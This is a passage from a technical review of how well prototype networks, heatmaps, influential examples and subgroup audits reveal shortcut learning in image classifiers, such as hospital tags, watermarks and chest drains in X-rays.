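A shift of 0% means the new box covers exactly the same area as the old one, and 100% means the two don't overlap. ProtoTree's accuracy fell the most even though its scores changed little, perhaps because one altered comparison can send a photograph down a different branch of the tree.

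These worst-case changes show that the box can leave out parts of the image that affect the score, but not how much an ordinary background matters. This is compatible with the deletion results, since a small area can be essential to a score while its surroundings also raise or lower it.

### False reassurance and false alarms

A prototype's picture can mislead an auditor looking for shortcuts if it marks the wrong part of the image. If the picture appears to show a bird's wing but the prototype's score depends partly on the water behind the bird, the auditor approves a model that uses a shortcut. If it appears to show a branch but the score comes from the bird sitting on it, the auditor reports a shortcut that doesn't exist, and may damage the model by deleting a useful prototype.

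Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how often prototypes seem to show background. Besides PRP, they used SmoothGrad, a heatmap method that averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. For each method, they kept the 2% of pixels marked as most important and used the outlines in the dataset to check how many lay on the bird. If fewer than 5% did, they counted the prototype as background.

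| Network | Background according to the original pictures | According to SmoothGrad | According to PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

For ProtoTree, 0.5% is one prototype. If PRP is right, an auditor who trusted the original pictures would have investigated roughly 70 prototypes to find at most one that really showed background. The researchers call this a "false sense of bias". ProtoPNet had fewer false alarms, probably because the researchers cropped its photographs closely around the birds, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

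The figures are weaker evidence that the networks ignored the background. Under the 5% rule, a prototype counts as showing the bird even if almost 95% of its important pixels lie elsewhere. SmoothGrad and PRP, the two better methods, also give considerably different results for ProtoTree. With VGG-19, about a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed background under either method, so some of the prototypes that seemed to show background probably did. Bontempelli and colleagues had also swapped backgrounds and found that ProtoPNet relied on the surroundings of some species.

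Cases of false reassurance are harder to count because nothing in the picture looks wrong. An intervention test on the background or the compression can reveal them, but comparing the picture with the bird's outline can't.

### How people judge the matches

The people who look at prototypes also make mistakes. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* with 19 online studies of 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which explains an existing network, and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. Participants did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

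In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was right. The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly, and guessing there would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species chosen out of four |
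|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, including ProtoPNet, which did best on this measure. ProtoTree's explanations hardly helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example of a decision tree, so the problem was not that they misunderstood decision trees.

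Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own scores (0.06). The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. The rank correlation was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, where a negative number apparently indicates agreement. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported p-values are consistent with only about ten data points, which is too few to rule out moderate agreement.

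*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. People differ widely when rating something as vague as similarity, which makes the ratings unreliable. The studies also hid the model's similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants did not see the evidence in the form the model uses. The unreliable ratings don't affect the two tasks in the table, but the missing scores might. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights.

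Nobody in these studies was looking for shortcuts, so the results are only indirect evidence about audits. They suggest that people tend to accept plausible matches, which would make false reassurance more likely. But someone looking for irrelevant cues might be more critical.

A smaller study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), used everyday photographs instead of bird photographs. Its 15 participants could guess the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but from ProtoTree's only 55% of the time. Even so, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's completely useful for identifying the class. An auditor may therefore have to look through many prototypes that mean little to them.

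### Making the box match the evidence

Carmichael and colleagues designed a new network, PixPNet, to address misplaced boxes. It takes its grid from an earlier layer, where each cell depends on less of the photograph. It calculates exactly which pixels can affect each cell and shows that whole area. Nothing outside the area can affect the prototype's score, so users aren't falsely reassured by a box that leaves out pixels that matter.

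To test the new maps, the researchers started with random noise and restored a photograph's pixels in the order of importance the maps assigned. In a version of the network where each cell was computed from 9.7% of the photograph on average, restoring 13.0% of the pixels returned a prototype to its original score. With ProtoPNet's maps, it took 84.1% of the pixels to do the same in that network.

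The version with the smaller field of view classified 75.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.8% for a version whose cells each had a field of view covering 52.5% of the photograph. The higher figure is close to the 80.2% reported for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs. But an area that covers half of a photograph will usually contain plenty of background, and the guarantee doesn't establish which pixels inside it matter.

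Sacha and colleagues kept the original design and changed the training. They pass each photograph through the network twice, once as it is and once with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out. If $s$ and $\bar s$ are the two maps of similarity to that prototype, training also minimises

$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s-\bar s\rVert_2 ,$$

which rewards the network for responding in the same way without the surroundings. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise.

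Without the two changes, altering the pixels outside the box lowered ProtoPNet's scores by 23.7% and its accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. With both changes, the scores fell by only 1.7% and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%, but the extra pass made training about 40% slower. Covering random rectangles alone, which adds almost no computation, limited the drop in scores to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%. ProtoPool improved much less, so the changes don't work equally well for every network.

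Both approaches make users less likely to be falsely reassured about the background, and better maps such as PRP reduce false alarms. None of them solves the compression problem. The traces of compression lie on the bird itself, so even a perfectly placed box would show an ordinary head or wing.

### Several pictures and purer prototypes

It can also be unclear which features of a single picture matter. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, a network that shows several training patches for each prototype so that people can look for what the patches have in common. In a user study, participants averaged 62.1% accuracy with these explanations and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's, which was no better than guessing. Showing several patches helps when one picture is ambiguous, and an auditor would more easily notice a tag that appeared in several of them. It wouldn't help with a cue that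 people can't see in any of the patches.

Purity measures calculate whether a prototype keeps responding to the same thing. PIP-Net's 92% score for matching body parts came from such a measure. Carmichael and colleagues used a broader measure called consistency. A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same body part in at least 80% of the photographs of its species in which that part is visible. By this measure, 24.9% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, compared with 47.6% to 69.5% for the main versions of PixPNet. To make networks comparable, the measure uses the same box size for all of them, even if their cells use information from much more of the photograph.

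A high purity score makes it more likely that a person will correctly name what the pictures show. But a prototype that always matches the bird's head could be responding to the head's shape, its colour or the image's file compression, so purity doesn't show that the network uses the same similarity the person sees.

### Comparing whole networks

Researchers have often tested prototype networks in different ways, which makes it hard to tell which improvements matter. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, lists this lack of standardised evaluation as an open problem. The other problems it lists are weak theoretical foundations, the number and quality of prototypes, the limited range of tasks and designs that researchers have tried, and obstacles to safe use in practice.

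In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) evaluated ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with 22 measures. They used PRP for all the prototype images, so the results don't simply reflect ProtoPNet's crude boxes.

PIP-Net did best overall. Its prototypes changed least when the researchers added mild noise outside the highlighted area, which suggests that its pictures left out less of the evidence. It also used fewer prototypes, so an auditor reviewing all of them for the bird dataset would look at about 858, compared with 2,000 for ProtoPNet.

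However, PIP-Net's pictures overlapped more with the background than ProtoPNet's did, and ProtoPool's overlapped most. Schlinge and colleagues suggest this is because both networks share prototypes between classes, and many species have the same kind of background. An auditor has more to check when prototypes overlap with the background, although such prototypes aren't necessarily shortcuts.

None of the networks had prototypes that all responded to a single body part each. A prototype's meaning often seemed clear in one photograph, but it responded to different parts in others. PIP-Net was slightly more consistent than the rest, but much less consistent than its purity score had suggested. This is partly because purity covers only the ten best matches, while Schlinge and colleagues looked at the whole test set. An auditor who looks at only the best matches may therefore miss other things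 that a prototype responds to, including a shortcut.

The study's results also cast doubt on whether pruning removes ProtoPNet's background prototypes, as it is meant to. Pruning deleted about 108 of 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, but the remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before.

These networks were 5 to 10% less accurate on birds than the original versions. The researchers used a 7 by 7 grid for PIP-Net instead of a 28 by 28 one, which may have made its prototypes less precise. They also calculated all 22 measures automatically. Kim and colleagues had found almost no correlation between automatic scores for the placement of Grad-CAM heatmaps and people's confidence in the predictions, so good scores don't guarantee that an explanation will help its reader.

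### Radiologists' ratings of prototypes

A few medical studies have asked experts to judge prototypes directly. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated ProtoPNet's prototypes from one to five by how specific each was to its class. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable, but only 50% of the benign ones, possibly because benign images have fewer distinctive features. The network might also be using something irrelevant in the benign images, but the ratings can't establish that.

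In *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (2024), two radiologists rated the three closest prototypes for each test image of a moderate or severe spinal fracture. They answered yes or no to whether each prototype was relevant and whether the highlighted parts looked alike. The ratings were mostly favourable, especially for the more severe fractures. *PIPNet3D* (2024), which applies PIP-Net to brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, combines two radiologists' ratings of 35 prototypes with a calculation of which brain regions each prototype covers. The calculation can reveal that a prototype covers different regions in different scans, even if its best example looks convincing.

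Experts are more likely than online participants to recognise a medically irrelevant patch, so their ratings can help find visible shortcuts. But a radiologist judges only the picture, and will probably approve a picture of a tumour even if the model's score depends on a tag outside the box or on compression artefacts inside it.

The same limitation applies to a proposal in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*. Clinicians would first discuss, name and describe each prototype, then correct the explanations as they used the model in their daily work. Prototypes that nobody could name would stand out early. But a wrong name could do harm, because colleagues who saw "tumour edge" beside a patch would have less reason to question it.

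## Shortcuts planted on purpose to compare explanation methods

Hoffmann and colleagues knew that ProtoPNet's prototypes had missed a shortcut because the team had planted it by compressing the photographs. When an auditor finds no shortcut in an ordinary model, the model may not have one or the explanation may have missed it. Researchers comparing explanation methods therefore plant a shortcut on purpose, so that they know what each method should find.

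### Building models with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. For each task, they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, only images from the pre-puberty group had the tag. They then trained a network in the ordinary way.

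They calculated each network's spurious score to check whether the network used its cue. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The normal models are essential to the comparison because an explanation that looks equally alarming for both kinds of model doesn't help an auditor tell them apart.

A tag that appears on every image in one class and nowhere else is a much cleaner cue than most real ones, such as the mixture of scanner, urgency and age that Badgeley and colleagues found in hip X-rays. A method that misses a planted tag will probably miss subtler cues too, but finding the tag doesn't show that it can find them.

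### Heatmaps and concept tests

With two kinds of model and two kinds of image, the researchers could make three comparisons.

| Measure | Explanation | What they compared it with | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, image with the cue | An ideal explanation that marks only the cue | The method finds the cue if the auditor picks the right image |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, same image | The explanation gives little warning |
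| False alarm | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, same image | A sound model looks as if it uses the shortcut |

For heatmaps, they calculated the similarity of two images on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

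| Heatmap method | Known signal, tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known signal, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none marked the blurred background. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag but the most prone to false alarms. The researchers also checked for false alarms by comparing the normal models' heatmaps with the ideal explanation. For dogs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 on the normal models and 0.71 on the models that relied on the tag, so an auditor who saw a bright tag in such a heatmap would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

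The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which means the heatmaps of spurious and normal models looked quite different even when the image had no tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. They are probably right, because heatmaps can differ for reasons unrelated to a tag, such as the random starting point of training. But confirming this would require comparing two normal models, and their tables don't include that comparison.

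Concept tests gave fewer false alarms. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the joints and bones that doctors use to judge age, and the researchers tested how much the predictions depended on each of these and on the planted cues. When they tested for the planted cues, the method revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but was poor at revealing reliance on the blur. When they tested only the joints and bones, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models.

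Another method cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name the cue. It isolated the tag as its own segment in only 25% of the examples, and it failed for the stripes and the blur.

### A measure that counts classes instead of cues

Adebayo and colleagues ranked training points using influence functions. These can be slow and inaccurate for large networks, so the team first trained a simple linear model to imitate each network and computed the rankings from that. The rankings therefore describe a close imitation of the network rather than the network itself. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

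When the query contained the planted cue (the tag, the stripes or the blur), the spurious models' top-ranked training images contained it more often than the normal models' did. When the query lacked the cue, the researchers found no significant difference between the two. But they based that result on the identical class metric, which measures how many of the top-ranked images share the query's class, not whether they contain the cue.

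Suppose an auditor queries a spurious model with a tagged hand from the pre-puberty group, and the ten most influential images are all tagged hands from that group, so the metric gives 100%. A normal model might retrieve seven hands from the group and three similar-looking hands from slightly older children, and score 70%. The spurious model then seems to have the better explanation. Now suppose the query has no tag, and each model retrieves seven hands from the right group. Both models score 70%, even if all seven of the spurious model's images are tagged and none of the normal model's are.

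Adebayo and colleagues see part of this problem, warning that the metric rises for spurious models and may give "illusory confidence" in them. But their finding for queries without the cue is weaker than it looks, because the metric could easily have missed a difference that counting tags would have shown.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* introduced the metric for a different purpose, which was to measure whether users would find an explanation plausible. People may ignore a model that calls an animal a cat because it resembles a certain dog. A separate test checked whether the explanation depends on the model at all. On the class test, influence functions retrieved a suitable example only 37% of the time on average, compared with 88% for nearest neighbours in the last layer and 99.6% for a method that compares the directions of gradients. These figures measure how convincing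 the examples would be to users, and an auditor looking for shortcuts has reason to worry about examples that convince too easily.

The original test also uses the model's predicted class, whereas Adebayo and colleagues use the true class. If a model mistakes a tagged adult hand for a child's and the ten retrieved examples are all children's hands, the explanation scores 100% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

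### Counting the cue itself

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) measured class matches and cue matches separately. They made a fixed alteration to some training images in one class, trained a network, and altered test images from the other classes in the same way. They kept the test images that the network now assigned to the altered class, since these had probably triggered the shortcut. A ranking passed if its top training image had been altered.

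The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Representer points and DualView both split a prediction into contributions from individual training images.

| Method | Top image has the predicted class | Top image has the planted alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 83.5% | 0% |
| Representer points | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| Gradient similarity (approximate) | 86.8% | 50.0% |
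| DualView | 86.8% | 43.0% |
| Random ranking | 10.0% | 3.0% |

The method with the fewest class matches found the cue most often, while influence functions scored well on class matches but never found the cue. The last column covers only 72 images because the alteration usually had no effect on this network. A random ranking would find nothing in 72 attempts about 11% of the time. But influence functions also scored zero on handwritten digits, where representer points scored 100%, so chance probably doesn't explain the result.

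Yolcu and colleagues note that influence functions favour training images with a high loss. A network that relies on the alteration can classify altered images easily, so their loss should be low, and this may keep influence functions from ranking them near the top. This can't be the whole explanation, because representer points also take the loss into account.

This result conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that influence functions did retrieve more images with the cue. Yolcu and colleagues calculated influence using only the network's final layer, while Adebayo and colleagues used a linear approximation based on activations from every layer. An auditor who finds no tags among the most influential images should therefore try another ranking method before drawing a conclusion. DualView makes this more practical because, after a short preparation, it explained a photograph in about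 0.003 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for influence functions. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, a later version of this work, also lists the amount of computation required as a main obstacle to using such rankings.

Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) built the same separation into *quanda*, a public toolkit for comparing ranking methods. One measure checks classes, and another checks how high training images with a planted cue rank. The second measure can leave out test images on which the shortcut probably had no effect. In their demonstration, a yellow box covered part of the image in 20% of the training photographs of pomegranates.

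Both tests start from a query that contains the cue, so they are a good way to check whether an auditor can use a ranking to confirm a suspicion. Neither test measures how often the cue appears among the top-ranked examples when the query lacks it, which would be more useful to an auditor with no suspicion.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The participants in Adebayo and colleagues' user study judged models that recognise dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings of those who knew about possible spurious signals ("told") and those who did not:

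| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw influential examples gave every model a 3. People who did not know about the shortcut gave a 4 when they saw no explanation, so the examples made this group more cautious. But they were just as cautious about the normal model, so the examples did not help them tell it apart from the model with the shortcut.

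Heatmaps and concept tests did slightly better with people who had not been warned about possible spurious signals, whose median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one. The researchers don't count a 3 as a rejection, which is reasonable when deciding whether to use a model, but the difference suggests that some of these people noticed a problem. The only median below 3 came from people who had been warned and saw a concept test. A concept test lists the cue by name on a chart with its score, so they had little searching to do.

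One-point differences between medians are not very reliable. People who knew about possible spurious signals but were shown no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, although they had no good reason to prefer it. It is also unclear from the ratings why influential examples failed. People may have overlooked the cue, or the examples they saw may not have contained it clearly enough.

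Adebayo and colleagues also did not test influential examples with highlighting, which had helped the graduate students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study. The ratings may therefore underestimate what people could do with a better display.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a study of how people use AI suggestions, gives another reason for caution. Examples led to more appropriate reliance than feature-based explanations did, but examples that looked good could also make people overconfident in wrong suggestions. The study cites similar work by Morrison and colleagues, in which domain experts were especially likely to accept a wrong recommendation if the examples supporting it were correct. Neither study was about shortcuts, but a tagged hand from the right age group is the same kind of example, because it fits the prediction and gives the viewer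 little reason to look further.

### A trained classifier as the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disagree with Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism. They object that the three measures have a different scale for each type of explanation and so cannot compare heatmaps with influential examples.

To illustrate the problem, they invented a set of ideal heatmaps and a set of pure noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, and the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise score almost 0 on the same similarity scale, so the results probably depend heavily on how researchers prepare the heatmaps. A score of 0.965 means little unless researchers have also scored noise.

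Their alternative is to replace the human reader with a classifier. It receives one explanation at a time and has to decide whether the explanation came from a spurious or a normal model. If it can't beat guessing, the explanations probably contain little information about the shortcut. In theory, if half of the explanations come from each kind of model, the lowest average loss any classifier could reach, measured in bits, is

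$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{normal}}, P_{\text{spurious}}).$$

Here $P_{\text{normal}}$ and $P_{\text{spurious}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if these distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers do not reach this limit and their loss is hard to estimate, so the researchers instead report accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance level.

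The researchers planted a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images. They did this with dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (computer-generated solid objects).

| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
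|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Influential examples did best for every cue in dSprites, and heatmaps did best for every cue in 3dshapes, where they were almost perfect. The ranking depends so much on the images that the study doesn't support preferring either method in general. It shows that all three types of explanation contain information about the shortcut.

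It is less clear that an auditor could use this information. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labeled by whether the model relied on the cue. From these labels it learned what a model with that particular shortcut looks like, even though nobody described the cue to it and many of the test images did not contain it. Cardozo and colleagues call the cue unknown, but an auditor who could train 70 models with the right shortcut for comparison would already know the cue, and could add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. A better test of unknown shortcuts would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and test it on models that rely on stripes. The researchers don't report such a test.

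The classifier also seems to have used traces that people can't see. In the experiment with invented explanations, the researchers worked out the ideal influential examples for models that rely on a stripe. For an image without a stripe from an unaffected class, the ideal examples were the same whether or not the model relied on a stripe, so the classifier could only guess and scored 0.496. With real influential examples from dSprites, it scored 0.829 on such images, so it must have used something other than the expected stripes to tell the models apart.

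The 3dshapes heatmaps are an even clearer case. The classifier scored between 0.984 and 1.00 on images from unaffected classes without the cue, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. They conclude that explanations often contain information people can't perceive, and that future work should look for ways to extract it.

Influential examples add a further complication because they come from the training set, which differed between the spurious and normal models. If one set contains more images with the cue, a ranking could reflect this even if the model ignores the cue. In the experiment with invented explanations, randomly chosen training images scored only 0.515, so the mix of images did not reveal the answer there. The researchers don't describe a similar check for the real rankings.

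These results are compatible with the user study, because a machine that can compare many labelled cases can detect a planted shortcut from explanations that don't help a person who sees only one model.

### Planted marks in chest X-rays

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) tested heatmaps and similar explanations on a medical task and judged them more favourably. The researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted one of three marks that resemble real faults: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area at the lower edge. They added the mark to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and to none of the others. The test images had the mark in the same proportions, so the AUC rose as the mark became more common and reached almost 1 when every positive image had it.

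The researchers measured what share of the mark's pixels were among the 10% that the explanation rated most important. A good explanation should score about 0 if the network doesn't use the mark, and higher the more the network relies on it. They also compared the explanations of each X-ray with and without the mark, which should differ if the mark changes the prediction.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates how much each segment of an image contributes to a prediction. It was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one segment and the lines don't. Attri-Net is a network that draws a map of each disease and then bases its prediction on those maps. In the example with bright lines, only Attri-Net marked them in a way a person could interpret. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network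 relied on the mark, which fits the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify such faults, which holds for an auditor who knows where to look. The main measure uses the known position of the mark, and they included only X-rays where adding the mark reversed the prediction, which an auditor without a suspicion couldn't select. The study tested no example-based methods and had no human participants, although the researchers describe tests with people as the ultimate assessment.

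### Prominent marks attract heatmaps

A bright mark in a heatmap may also reflect the image more than the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* by training networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In another, half of each class had it, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks.

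The first kind of network did use the watermark. Its AUC was 0.92 on photographs with the same pattern but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced photographs scored 0.89 on both.

The researchers then applied five heatmap methods to all the networks. When a test photograph had a watermark, the pixels under it received about twice the average importance, whichever photographs the network had trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the network had trained on informative or useless watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. Watermarks received the most importance in the heatmaps of networks trained without them. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures.

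Another version of the test used a cue that covers the whole image, with many photographs of animals darkened and many of vehicles brightened. The networks relied heavily on brightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it was no longer correlated with the label. The share of importance that the heatmaps gave to brightness depended mostly on how bright the test photograph was, and hardly at all on which photographs the network had trained on.

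These are averages over many photographs, and the watermark was a fairly weak shortcut. The first kind of network still had an AUC of 0.86 on photographs without watermarks, so it must also have learned a lot about cats and dogs. Heatmaps might show a clearer difference for a model with a spurious score above 0.85, but the brightness results suggest that a stronger shortcut doesn't necessarily help. Clark and colleagues recommend re-examining earlier studies in which a heatmap seemed to reveal a shortcut.

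One way to separate a mark's prominence from a model's reliance on it is to keep the mark the same and change only how often it appears in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* does this for heatmaps drawn on training examples. The researchers trained small networks to distinguish dogs, ships and cars, with a patch on a growing share of the dogs. They then added the patch to photographs of ships and identified the training pixels that had influenced the predictions. As the share grew, the networks made more mistakes on ships with a patch and dogs without one, and more of the most important pixels lay inside the patch. The patch was equally prominent throughout, so prominence alone can't explain the increase. However, a larger share also means more of the training dogs have a patch to highlight.

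Clark and colleagues' results are also relevant to example-based methods that use heatmaps to explain a match. Two of the heatmap methods they tested were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which is also the basis of Gautam and colleagues' prototype maps and of BiLRP. The prototype maps and BiLRP explain a similarity score instead of a class score, so the results may not apply to them. If the results do apply, the highlighted text in Kauffmann and colleagues' pairs of X-rays is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seemed.

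## Chest drains and patient race: shortcuts found by comparing groups

An auditor who trusts neither examples nor heatmaps can run a subgroup audit instead. Researchers have compared groups of patients to study two cues in chest X-rays: chest drains, which are tubes that anyone can learn to spot, and the patient's race, which radiologists generally believe they can't tell from an X-ray.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

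Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray usually means that someone has already diagnosed the condition. A detector is most useful for patients who don't yet have a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a publicly available network on ChestX-ray14. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

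A radiologist first found the problem by looking through the images the network got wrong and noticing that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each test image showed a drain, which made it possible to measure the problem by comparing groups.

Browsing the images would also have revealed the drains. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, looked at about 100 random images from each class and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. In many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the dataset's test set, or 63%. At these rates, six to eight of ten random cases would show a drain.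 As with a text tag that appears on most images in a class, a row of nearest neighbours would look much the same whether or not the network relied on drains.

It is less clear that a viewer without medical training would pick out the drains, since hospital patients often have other tubes and wires. People can learn to spot drains when they know to look for them. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging studied what drains look like, then labelled X-rays until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with a drain.

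Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a method that lets a viewer compare groups of images. They clustered the pneumothorax images by their representations and selected two clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many. A viewer shown ten images from each cluster side by side would see drains in about eight from the first and two from the second, and could well notice the difference. The method did not work as well on bone X-rays, where surgical hardware was about equally common in both clusters (26% and 29%).

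### Other reasons for a gap

A difference between groups doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. The labels may be worse in one group. When Oakden-Rayner checked 50 pneumothorax labels, 90% were correct overall, but only 60% of those for patients without a drain were. Suppose the network ranked every real pneumothorax as well as it ranked those with drains, and ranked the mislabelled images no better than chance. Its measured AUC for patients without drains would be

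$$0.6 \times 0.94 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.76,$$

which is almost exactly the 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. The 60% comes from only about ten images, so this calculation can't show that label errors caused the gap, only that they could have. The researchers themselves expected better labels to be one reason for the higher score with drains.

A model may also do worse on one group because that group is harder to diagnose. The same study examined the Australian hip fracture model that had passed Badgeley and colleagues' matching test. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a gap that can be explained without a shortcut.

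The choice of patients without pneumothorax for comparison matters too. Pedersen and colleagues trained a classifier on the representations of MedCLIP, a medical model that links images and text. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This small gap doesn't show that the classifier ignores drains, because the researchers also divided the patients without pneumothorax by drain. Within each group, drains can't help a model tell who has a pneumothorax, so a model that relied on drains alone would score 0.5 in both. It would score high on pneumothorax patients with drains only if the comparison included patients with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax. Adding or removing a drain in the same X-ray would be a more direct test.

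### Race in X-rays that look alike

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, then used several datasets to try to find out how the networks did it.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same dataset | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, different dataset | 0.96–0.98 |
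| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

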